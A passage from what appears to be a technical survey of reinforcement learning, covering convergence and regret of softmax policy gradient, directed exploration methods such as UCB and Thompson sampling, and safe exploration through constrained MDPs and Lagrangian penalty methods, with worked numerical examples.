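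This leads to a trade-off between speed and certainty. If a method commits to the best action at the same rate as to some inferior one, and meets a technical condition about how it responds to the best action, it can either be guaranteed to reach the best policy or have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. Natural policy gradient can avoid this trade-off by first subtracting a suitable baseline between the best and second-best rewards. Inferior actions then lose probability whenever the agent takes them, so the method converges quickly and is guaranteed to reach the best policy. However, to set that baseline, the designer would already need to know most of what the agent is supposed to learn.

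The analysis assumes that each action always gives the same reward, so the only randomness is in the agent's choice of action. Mei and colleagues call this a significant limitation. The assumption hardly weakens the negative results, because noiseless bandits are a special case of noisy ones, but the positive result for softmax policy gradient needed a new proof for noisy rewards.

### What "eventually" hides

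In *Small steps no more* (2025), Mei, Dai and others prove that with noisy rewards, the plain softmax method reaches the best action with probability 1 for any constant learning rate. They assume that no two actions have the same average reward.

The core of the argument is that the agent can't take a single action forever. If it did from some point on, the probabilities of the other actions would add up to a finite number over time, because the agent takes an action infinitely often if that action's probabilities add up to infinity. The steps on the favoured action's parameter are proportional to the total probability of the other actions, so they would also add up to a finite number. Every parameter would then stay bounded, so every probability would stay above some positive number and the agent would keep taking every action, which contradicts the assumption.

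So at least two actions are chosen infinitely often. The average reward eventually exceeds the reward of the worst of these actions, so that action's parameter falls. If the best action were chosen only finitely often, its parameter would stay finite, and the worst action could not keep being chosen more often than the best one, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning then rules out the remaining inferior actions one by one.

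Li, Wei and colleagues had reached a much gloomier result four years earlier. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs MDPs with at most three actions per state on which softmax policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where |S| is the number of states, γ the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ constants. The optimal values are close to 1. This happens with exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and starting states spread evenly, so neither bad luck nor a bad start explains it.

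The construction is a chain of states. In each one, the agent can stop for a reward of about 0.5 or carry on towards one close to 1. Carrying on is better only if the agent also acts well in later states, which at first it doesn't. Carrying on therefore looks like the worst choice, and its probability falls until the agent has learned what to do further along. By then the probability is tiny, and learning in this state goes through its own plateau. Li and colleagues show that each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places nearer the end. If the first states to be learned take 1,000 steps, then, ignoring constants, the minimum times for every second state further from the end are about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion steps.

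The two results are compatible. The convergence proof covers a single state and doesn't limit how long convergence takes, while the chain shows how long it can take when a plateau in one state delays learning in the next. With exact gradients, softmax policy gradient also eventually reaches the optimum on such chains.

The wait can be extremely long in a single state too. Suppose the two actions again pay 1 and 0.9 and start out equally likely, but the agent now uses the plain softmax method with η = 10. If it tries the worse action first, that action's probability rises to 99.99%. The probability that the agent takes the worse action at every one of the first million steps, including the first, is about 33%. The theorem guarantees that the probability of taking only the worse action goes to zero as the number of steps grows, but halving it from 33% takes about 260,000 times as many steps.

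Simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same pattern. They used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged. At 100, one run was still far from the best policy at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The successful runs at high rates ended closest to the optimum.

### How small must the steps be?

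Regret shows how much reward is lost during learning more clearly than convergence does. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies a sharp threshold in the learning rate for two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the learning rate is a little below Δ, the gap between the two actions' average rewards, but can grow as a power of the number of rounds if the rate is above Δ.

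With a gap of Δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, the paper's regret bound is about 74 after 10,000 rounds and 120 after a million. With η = 1, there is a problem with the same gap on which regret grows roughly like T^0.9, or about sixtyfold between 10,000 and a million rounds. That growth is close to linear, even though the method is certain to find the best action eventually. In the paper's experiments, most runs either converged cleanly or under-sampled the best action through the last round.

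The designer usually doesn't know the gap, but for two actions, setting η to √(ln T / T) still keeps regret to the order of √(T ln T).

With more actions, the learning rate η may need to be much smaller. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous-time version of policy gradient on a problem with many bad actions and two good ones separated by a small gap Δ. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it, but noise decides which gains more. By the time the bad actions are gone, the policy has nearly settled on one of the good actions at random. Regret then grows linearly unless η is of the order of Δ² or smaller, or about 0.01 for a gap of 0.1, up to a constant.

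Lattimore (2026) proves in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* that a small enough learning rate η avoids the problem in discrete time. But for ten actions, 10,000 rounds, and gaps in mean reward between the best action and the others ranging from 0.1 to 1, the proof requires η below about 0.000007. No parameter could then move by more than 0.07 in the whole run, so the policy would still be almost uniform at the end.

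The exact requirement is unsettled. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports logarithmic regret for learning rates that shrink only in inverse proportion to the number of actions, as Baudry and colleagues had conjectured. This may be compatible with Lattimore's example, which covers horizons only up to a limit that grows exponentially with the number of actions. Logarithmic regret beyond that limit would be of little use to anyone who has to stop before reaching it.

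### When actions share parameters

All of these guarantees apply to tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every action in every state. A neural network uses the same weights in many states, so a step that improves the policy in one state also changes it in others. Because of this sharing, the policy can get stuck permanently, even when the gradients are exact.

A policy with one weight is enough to see this. Suppose a robot sees a number x and takes a shortcut with probability σ(wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and w is the only weight. When x = 1 the shortcut gains 1, and when x = 10 it loses 0.5. Staying on the road pays 0. Over one trial of each kind, the average total is

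$$J(w) = \sigma(w) - 0.5\,\sigma(10w)$$

With a large weight w, the robot always takes the shortcut and earns 0.5. But at w = 0 the gradient is negative, because the robot's choice in the second kind of trial is ten times as sensitive to w. Small gradient steps therefore lower w to about −0.29, where the robot earns 0.40 and the gradient is zero. To reach 0.5 from there, w would have to rise past 0.29, where the robot earns only 0.10. With a separate parameter for each situation, the same method would approach the full reward of 1.

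A large network can treat the two situations more independently than a single weight can, so this example is weak evidence of how often real networks get stuck. It does show why a proof for tables doesn't automatically apply to function approximation, which *Small steps no more* lists as an open question.

Mei and Osband tested this boundary with a method that multiplies each action's term in the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the advantage times the surprise, −ln π(a), and is close to zero for rare actions that do worse than average. In the limiting version, actions with negative advantage drop out. In the three-action example, the pushes become +0.0010 for the best action and −0.0009 for the second-best. For tabular policies, they prove that the limiting version reaches the best policy, and that the time it takes to escape a corner grows only with the logarithm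 of how unlikely the best action is.

With shared parameters the proof fails, and the paper gives an exact counterexample in which the method can stop at an inferior policy because updates from different states move the weights in different directions. Nevertheless, on a bandit version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a neural network trained this way recovered from bad starting points faster than one trained with standard policy gradient. The paper concludes that the counterexample is more a limit of the theory than a practical obstacle. One image-labelling task is weak evidence for that, particularly since the agent's choices don't affect which image comes next.

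### Paying the policy to stay random

The most familiar remedy is an entropy bonus. Policy entropy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always takes the same action. The method maximises J + τH instead of J, where τ sets the size of the bonus. The gradient has the same form as before, except that r(a) − τ ln π(a) replaces r(a), so rarer actions get a larger bonus. At τ = 0.1, an action with probability 0.01 gets 0.46 added to its reward, while one with probability 0.98 gets 0.002.

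The price is that the method now converges to the best policy for the wrong objective. In a bandit, that policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(r(a)/τ), so it never stops taking inferior actions. For the example with three actions:

| τ | Push on best | Push on second-best | Reward lost per round in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0069 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.0060 | less than 0.00001 |
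| 0.1 | 0.0056 | −0.0021 | 0.027 |

The small bonus barely reduces the agent's reward, but learning still favors the second-best action. The large bonus reverses the direction of the updates, but the agent then earns 0.027 less per round while the bonus remains. A designer can start with a large τ and lower it during training, but if it is lowered too early, the agent can get stuck on the second-best action again. The right time to lower it depends on reward gaps that nobody knows in advance.

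The entropy bonus also does not depend on what an action does. The worst action gets the same 0.46 as the best, and with 1,000 such actions instead of one, the final loss at τ = 0.1 would rise from 0.027 to about 0.10 a round. If some of the rare actions are dangerous, the agent earns the bonus for those too. Entropy bonuses are also used to train language models, whose policies lose entropy quickly.

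### Restarts and ensembles

A designer can also do several training runs, accepting that some will fail, and keep the best policy. If each run fails independently with probability 0.4, five runs all fail about 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues prove that for natural and normalised policy gradient, a number of runs proportional to ln(1/δ) is enough that, with probability 1 − δ, at least one converges exponentially fast to the best policy. They think this explains why the results of practical algorithms vary so much between random seeds, and why trying several seeds helps.

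Five runs need five times the data and computing power, though they can run at the same time. The designer also has to find out which run produced the best policy. If each episode's reward is 0 or 1, telling apart two policies whose average rewards differ by 0.1 takes about 700 test episodes of each. This may be practical in a simulator, but five robots learning in the yard tip over about five times as often as one.

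Repeating the training helps only if chance determines which runs fail. On Li and colleagues' chain, every run that starts from the uniform policy and uses exact gradients follows the same slow path. In the one-weight example, runs that start at w = 0 and take small steps all end near −0.29, and only a run that starts above 0.29 finds the better policy.

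## How can an agent explore on purpose rather than at random?

The simplest way to keep an agent from settling too early is to make it act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the best estimate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any action at random. A purely greedy agent can get stuck on a worse action permanently, but an ε-greedy agent avoids this because it keeps collecting data on every action. However, it continues to explore even when it no longer needs the data. With two arms whose average rewards are 0.6 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the agent pulls the worse arm in at least 5% of rounds forever, so its regret grows by at least 0.005 a round.

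Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks like 1/t, where t is the round. Their schedule is ε = cK/(d²t), capped at 1, for K arms, a constant c and a number d no larger than the gap in mean reward between the two best arms. With K = 2, d = 0.1 and c = 5, the agent acts entirely at random for the first 1,000 rounds. A well-tuned version of this rule had the lowest regret on most of their test problems, but its regret rose quickly when c was poorly tuned, and no single value of c worked well on all of the problems.

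Random exploration also spreads its trials evenly. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three actions that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, 400 of 1,000, and 2 of 5. The second action is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could still be the best, yet ε-greedy tries the second and third equally often.

### A chain of twenty steps

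Random exploration is merely wasteful in a bandit, but it can be hopeless in a task with many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with two actions at each. One action leads to the next step, the other ends the episode, and the only reward comes at the end of the chain. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward about once in 2²⁰ episodes, or about once in a million. ε-greedy does no better, because every estimate is zero until the first success, so the greedy choice is also random.

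If the chain is deterministic, a single trial shows where an action leads. Of the 40 combinations of state and action, 20 are wrong. An agent that heads for an untried combination in every episode rules out one wrong action with each failure, so it needs at most 21 episodes. Choosing actions for the information they are expected to bring is called directed exploration.

### Upper confidence bounds

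The best-known directed method for bandits is UCB1, which comes from the same paper by Auer and colleagues. It pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score

$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where x̄ is the arm's average reward so far, n the number of times the agent has pulled it, and t the number of rounds so far. Say that after 104 rounds one arm has averaged 0.5 over 100 pulls and the other 0.4 over 4 pulls. Their scores are 0.80 and 1.92, so the agent pulls the second arm. If that arm's average stays at 0.4, the agent pulls it about 54 times in a row before its score drops below the first arm's.

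The score is the upper end of a confidence interval. For any given number of pulls, the true average lies above it with probability at most t⁻⁴, which is about one in 117 million here. Since ln t keeps growing, an arm's score slowly rises while the agent isn't pulling it, so the agent eventually tries every arm again.

The regret bound follows from asking how long a worse arm can keep winning. Let Δ be the gap between its average and the best one. After 8 ln T/Δ² pulls, its bonus is at most Δ/2, and it can then win only if one of the confidence intervals is wrong. Each pull costs Δ, so

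$$\mathrm{Reg}_T \le \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \Bigl(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Bigr)\sum_i \Delta_i$$

The bound on the loss holds only if rewards are between 0 and 1 and each arm's average reward doesn't change over time. For two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.1, the bound is about 1,105 after a million rounds, while an agent that always pulled the worse arm would lose 100,000. Before about round 7,100, the bound is useless because it's higher than the loss from always pulling the worse arm.

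Logarithmic growth in regret is the best possible on a fixed problem. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that any strategy that does well across a whole family of problems must keep pulling inferior arms at a logarithmic rate. For two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to a regret of about 4.9 ln T, or 68 after a million rounds. The bound guaranteed for UCB1 is 16 times higher, and its wide intervals also hurt its performance in the simulations by Zhou and colleagues.

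These logarithmic results are consistent with the lower bound of order √(AT) for A arms because that bound lets the problem depend on T. Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain the bound in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*. After T rounds, some arm has had at most T/A pulls, which is too few to tell an average reward of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + √(A/T). If that arm is the best one, the agent can lose √(A/T) in most rounds, or about √(AT) in total. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this gap is 0.014. UCB1 comes close to the √(AT) limit. For two arms, its regret is at most ΔT and at most about 8 ln T/Δ, and the smaller of these is at most √(8T ln T) for any Δ.

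### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper on clinical trials, uses random guesses about each arm instead of optimistic ones. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward. In every round, it draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent starts with no prior knowledge, the distribution for an arm with S successes and F failures is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, so each update adds 1 to one of the two parameters.

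The agent pulls each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best arm, given the data so far. In the example by Russo and colleagues, these probabilities are 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The agent keeps testing the arm with five trials and drops the one that is almost certainly inferior.

Researchers largely ignored Thompson sampling until about 2011, when two papers reported strong practical results. Proofs followed, including a worst-case regret bound of order √(NT ln T) for N arms over T rounds in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012). The newest guarantee concerns mistakes, which are rounds in which the agent doesn't choose the best arm, however small the loss. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) proves that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes on average as any other policy. Sellke and Valiant credit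 the proof to an early version of the language model GPT-5.6.

With a single round left, the factor of two takes one line to derive. If arm i is the best with probability qᵢ and q is the largest of these, the safest guess is wrong with probability 1 − q. Thompson sampling is wrong with probability

$$1-\sum_i q_i^2 \;\le\; 1-q^2 = (1-q)(1+q) \;\le\; 2(1-q)$$

The hard part of the proof is showing that the factor doesn't grow over many rounds, where each choice also affects what the agent learns. The theorem requires independent arms and an agent that starts with the correct prior distribution, which few real agents have.

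Sampling has a large advantage over optimism when a decision combines many uncertain parts. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each visitor a list of items and earns 1 if the visitor clicks on any of them. The average regret over 20,000 visitors was:

| Method | 100 of 1,000 items shown | 10 of 50 items shown |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72 | 183 |
| Plain greedy | 135 | 334 |
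| UCB, standard bonus | 1,223 | 711 |
| UCB, bonus tuned to the problem | 115 | 160 |

With the longer list, standard UCB did nine times worse than plain greedy. UCB scores a list as if all 100 items were at the top of their confidence intervals at once, which almost never happens. A Thompson sample is too high for some items and too low for others, so the errors mostly cancel out. With the shorter list, UCB did best when its bonus was cut to a tenth of the standard size, but a real website couldn't run the whole experiment in advance to find that setting.

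### Sampling a whole world

Thompson sampling extends naturally to problems with many states. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses one such extension, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). At the start of each episode, the agent draws one complete MDP from its beliefs, works out the best policy for that MDP, and follows it until the episode ends.

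Keeping the same sample for the whole episode is essential, as an example in Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, shows. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure worth 1 or a bomb that costs 1, with equal probability. Reaching the chest takes N moves to the right, each with a small cost, and the diver has to learn in every cell which of two buttons means "right". For N = 20, the times needed to learn the best policy are:

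| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 10.5 on average |
| Optimism | At most 20 |
| Posterior sampling | At most about 40 on average |
| Greedy with random perturbations | On the order of a million |
| Exploring only for information from the next step | May never learn |
| Pure exploitation | May never learn |

An agent that values information only one step ahead fails here because, once it knows the buttons in the first cell, moving right again reduces its reward and gives it no immediate information. It has to accept this penalty for several steps to reach a place where it can learn, which the paper calls deep exploration. An optimistic agent does this because it acts as if the chest held treasure. A sampling agent does it in about half of its episodes. If it drew a new sample at every step, it would often turn back halfway.

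The original bound on PSRL's regret was of order HS√(AT), where H is the length of an episode and S is the number of states. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improved this to H√(SAT), which is ten times smaller for 100 states, and reported that PSRL did far better than optimistic algorithms in simulations. Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors and apply to regret averaged over the prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the agent may therefore still learn slowly on some hard problems, and later algorithms add optimism to PSRL to handle them.

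For problems that never reset, the known lower bound is of order √(DSAT). D is the average time the fastest policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the agent can break something for good, D is infinite, so guarantees based on D fail, as Moldovan and Abbeel warned.

### Paying for information

UCB and Thompson sampling only take actions that might be the best, which can make them learn much more slowly than necessary. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example in which one of K arms pays 1 and the others pay 0. An extra arm pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the index of the arm that pays 1. The agent knows all this except θ. The extra arm never pays more than 1/2, so UCB and Thompson sampling never pull it. With K = 100, they try the other arms one at a time and make about 50 wrong pulls on average. A single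 pull of the extra arm would reveal θ at a loss of less than 1.

Information-directed sampling, the method they propose, compares an action's cost with what it teaches. In each round, the agent picks the probabilities π for its actions that minimise the information ratio

$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where Δ(π) is the expected regret in this round and g(π) is the expected information gain about which action is best. In the example, pulling one of the 100 ordinary arms has an expected regret of 0.99 and brings 0.08 bits, so its ratio is about 12. The extra arm has an expected regret of 0.97 but brings 6.6 bits, for a ratio of 0.14.

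A low ratio guarantees low regret because the amount the agent can learn is limited. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the regret in a round with information gain g is at most √(Ψg). The total gain over all T rounds can't exceed the initial uncertainty about the best action, measured by its entropy H₀, so the total regret is at most √(ΨH₀T).

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) extends the method to problems with many states by counting the information the agent gains over several steps. The main obstacle is computation, since the agent needs a prior and must calculate the information gain of every option. *Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2024) notes that the guarantees also apply mostly to agents with a prior.

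### What large systems do instead

An agent with a camera rarely sees the same image twice, so it can't count visits to states. It also can't compute exact beliefs about the millions of weights in a neural network. Large systems therefore use approximate versions of these ideas.

#### Novelty bonuses

The most common approach adds a bonus to the reward for reaching unfamiliar states. With few states, the bonus might be proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state. Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error. It feeds each observation into a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to produce the same output. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations, so the size of the error sets the bonus.

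*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes bonuses based on everything the agent has ever seen from bonuses that start afresh in each episode. One of the latter, E3B, turns an observation into a vector of features φ and pays

$$b = \phi^{\top} C^{-1} \phi, \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top}$$

where the sum covers earlier observations in the same episode. If every position has its own feature and λ = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the second and 0.1 on the tenth, so E3B works like a visit count. It can fail when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, because a new room that looks exactly like an old one earns no novelty bonus.

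Another weakness is that the agent has to reach a state before it can receive the bonus there. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses the errors of an ensemble of models to add a bonus directly to the estimated value of each action. This makes untried actions attractive from the start.

Novelty bonuses can also reduce performance on the task. In language model training, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) reports that adding a bonus directly to the reward made results worse, but using it to train separate explorer models helped. With a small model, the average score on five mathematics tests rose from 45.6 to 48.9. However, the ordinary method reached 47.3 with four times as many training steps, and explorers with a different measure of novelty reached only 47.4, so the benefit of exploration itself was modest.

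#### Ensembles

A group of models trained on slightly different data can stand in for a distribution of beliefs, because their predictions differ more where data are scarce. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action. The agent picks one of the models at random and follows it for a whole episode, which approximates Thompson sampling. It learned faster and scored higher than the standard method on most of the Atari games tested. This showed that deep exploration could work with large neural networks as well as with small tables of states.

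#### Returning before exploring

An agent can also forget how to return to a promising state, or fail to reach it because it keeps exploring on the way. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore in 2019 to address both problems in games with very rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, picks a promising one, returns to it without exploring, and then explores from there.

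An agent that always returns to the furthest state it has reached needs only one correct random choice to advance along the chain of 20 steps. Each correct choice takes two attempts on average, so the agent completes the chain in about 40 attempts, even if it never remembers which actions were wrong. A simulator can reload a saved state instantly, but a robot has to travel back to it, and may not be able to after a serious accident. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such methods as part of a wider shift from simple novelty bonuses towards setting goals and planning how to reach them.

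### Distraction by noise

A bonus for surprise can keep an agent in front of a television showing static, because the next image is always unpredictable. Suppose the bonus is the squared error of a prediction, and the outcome is a fair coin toss coded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which still earns the agent a bonus of 0.25 on every toss. Bonuses based on visit counts have a similar problem because every image of static counts as a new state.

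One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for being wrong. Once it has learned that the coin is fair, its error stays at 0.25 and the bonus drops to zero. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops one such method, learning progress monitoring. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent kept finding new states, and its bonus faded as it ran out of things to discover. The paper also warns that bonuses based on how different a state looks from earlier ones tend to favour random states early in training, when the agent has little to compare them with.

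Rewarding progress doesn't stop an agent from learning facts it has no use for. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can choose which products to display. Displaying all of them is always best, because each customer then picks a favourite. A shop that values any information about a customer's tastes may hide the favourite to find out what comes second, then hide that too. Information-directed sampling avoids this because it values only information about which action is best, which the shop already knows.

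### Why optimism alone is dangerous

All these methods send the agent toward options it has little data on, some of which may be harmful. UCB1 starts by trying every option once, so if one of a hundred untried routes destroys the robot, the robot will take it unless something else stops the experiment first. A novelty bonus can even reward a crash off a ramp, because the view from the bottom is new to a robot that has never crashed.

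In the diver example by Osband and colleagues, a chest is as likely to hold a bomb as treasure, but an optimistic agent acts as if it holds treasure until it has opened it. An agent that uses Thompson sampling opens the chest almost as soon. Once it knows the way, it heads for the chest in half of its episodes, so it has a 97% chance of opening it within five episodes. In the example, a bomb only takes away one point and the agent avoids the chest from then on, so opening it is worth the risk. If the bomb destroyed the agent, there would be no later episodes in which to use what it had learned.

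A larger penalty for the bomb doesn't fix this, because an optimistic agent still plans as if the chest held treasure. The designer has to combine optimism about reward with pessimism about harm, as Moldovan and Abbeel did for their rover.

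## What does it mean to explore safely, and do limits on average harm achieve it?

Cost is the signal that records harm separately from reward. A limit on cost can apply to its average, the chance that it is high, its value in the worst outcomes, or its value at every step. A policy that meets one of these limits can badly fail another.

### Four ways to limit harm

The most common formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is an MDP with an added cost c and a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

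$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr]\le d$$

where J(π) is the expected return. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

Other requirements look beyond the average. Let C be the total cost of one episode:

- A limit on the probability of harm requires P(C > b) ≤ δ for some threshold b.
- A limit on the worst tail applies to the average cost over the worst few percent of episodes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *TRC* (2023) is one training method that uses it.
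- Safety at every step means that the agent never enters an unsafe state.

Suppose one policy costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest, while another costs 1 in every episode:

| Measure | Costs 100 in 1% of episodes | Costs 1 in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a cost above 10 | 1% | 0% |
| Average cost over the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 1 |
| Share of episodes with any harm | 1% | 100% |

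The worst 5% of episodes under the first policy have an average cost of 20, because 1% of all episodes cost 100 and the other 4% cost nothing. A CMDP that limits the average cost to 1 accepts both policies. That is reasonable if the cost counts scratches on parcels, but not if 1 stands for a bump and 100 for a serious injury. The limit on probability ignores how bad the harm is. If the bad episodes cost 10,000 instead of 100, their probability would still be 1%, but the average over the worst 5% would rise to 2,000.

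Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object to averages as a measure of safety. They give the example of a self-driving car, which has to keep its distance at every moment because a single step can cause a collision. They define safety as staying within a given set of safe states. In a random environment, the probability of staying there usually shrinks over time. If the chance of staying safe at each step is 99.9%, for example, the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 37%. They look for the policy that makes this probability shrink most slowly.

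Discounting can also hide harm that happens late. With γ = 0.99, damage at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as the same damage at the start, so a policy can do its damage late and still satisfy the CMDP limit. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the corresponding limit on the long-run average.

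### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

Each of these limits can apply to the finished policy alone or to every policy the agent uses while it learns. Limiting the finished policy is enough if training takes place in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody. If the agent explores in the real world, the limit has to hold during learning too, and an agent with no prior knowledge can't guarantee that.

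Suppose a robot must choose between two unmarked buttons, one of which destroys it. The robot has no data when it makes its first choice, so it presses the left button with the same probability p whichever one is dangerous. It destroys itself with probability p if the left button is dangerous and 1 − p if the right one is. The larger of these probabilities is at least 50%. With ten buttons, only one of them safe, the same argument gives a worst-case probability of at least 90%. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because the harm comes before the robot has learned anything.

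Proofs of safety during learning therefore assume some prior knowledge, usually a policy that the designer knows to be safe. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues consider this assumption realistic in many settings (*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, 2023). For a racing car that has to stay on the track, the safe policy could be to drive very slowly.

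If the limit is on expected cost, the agent can experiment to some extent when its safe policy costs less than the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy costs 5, and no episode can cost more than 1,000. The agent can then try a completely unknown policy in a randomly chosen 2% of episodes, because its expected cost is at most 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 24.9. If the limit is zero, the agent can't try anything unknown unless it has further knowledge, for instance that similar states are similarly safe. Methods with certified safe sets use such knowledge to explore.

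### A price on harm

Lagrangian methods turn the limit into a price λ for each unit of cost. They work with the expression

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

and repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure its average cost Ĉ.
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.
3. Train the policy to earn more reward minus λ times the cost.

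With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step of 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15. If the measured cost were 10, λ would fall by 0.15, though never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the limit. A policy gradient method then uses an action's reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage as the overall advantage, so turning PPO into PPO-Lagrangian takes little new code.

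If some policy can satisfy a CMDP's limit, there is a penalty weight at which the maximum of L equals the best reward achievable within the limit. However, several policies may maximize L at that weight, and some of them may break the limit.

Suppose a fast policy earns 10 and costs 50, while a slow one earns 5 and costs nothing. With a limit of 25, the best solution is to choose between them by a coin toss, which earns 7.5 on average. The right penalty per unit of cost, λ, is 0.1, because the fast policy is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5, the same as the slow one. But an agent that starts with λ = 0 picks the fast policy, and its cost of 50 raises λ to 0.25. The fast policy is then worth −2.5, so the agent switches to the slow one, which brings λ back down to 0. As this cycle repeats, costs alternate between 50 and 0, so their average meets the limit exactly, but every second episode costs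 twice the limit. With a smaller step, λ stays close to 0.1, but the agent still switches policies whenever λ crosses that value.

A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost swings more slowly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace many violations during training to such oscillation and overshoot. The standard update to the penalty reacts only to accumulated excess cost. They add one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, as in the PID controllers used in thermostats and motors. The penalty then rises as soon as the cost does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, tested only in simulation.

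### Violations that cancel

Whether the alternating agent counts as safe depends on how one adds up its violations. Let C_k be the expected cost of the policy in episode k. Two common totals over K episodes are

$$\text{weak: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-d)\qquad\qquad \text{strong: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\,C_k-d)$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and costs alternate between 50 and 0 over 1,000 episodes. The weak total is 0, because the episodes under the limit cancel those over it. The strong total is 12,500, because it counts only the episodes over the limit. Müller and colleagues point out that earlier regret bounds for Lagrangian methods covered only the weak total, so an agent could satisfy them and still far exceed the limit throughout learning.

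Their own method uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty based on the square of the excess cost. The effect is easy to calculate in the example with two policies. Let q be the probability of choosing the fast one, so that the reward is 5 + 5q and the cost 50q. The ordinary Lagrangian is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at one end unless the price is exactly right. The augmented version is

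$$5+5q-\frac{1}{2\eta}\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta(50q-25)\bigr)^2$$

With η = 0.01 and λ = 0, this is largest at q = 0.7, where the cost is 35. λ then rises to 0.1. From the second episode on, the maximum is at q = 0.5, where the cost is 25 and λ stops changing. The strong total is 10 instead of 12,500. This calculation assumes that the agent already knows the rewards and costs.

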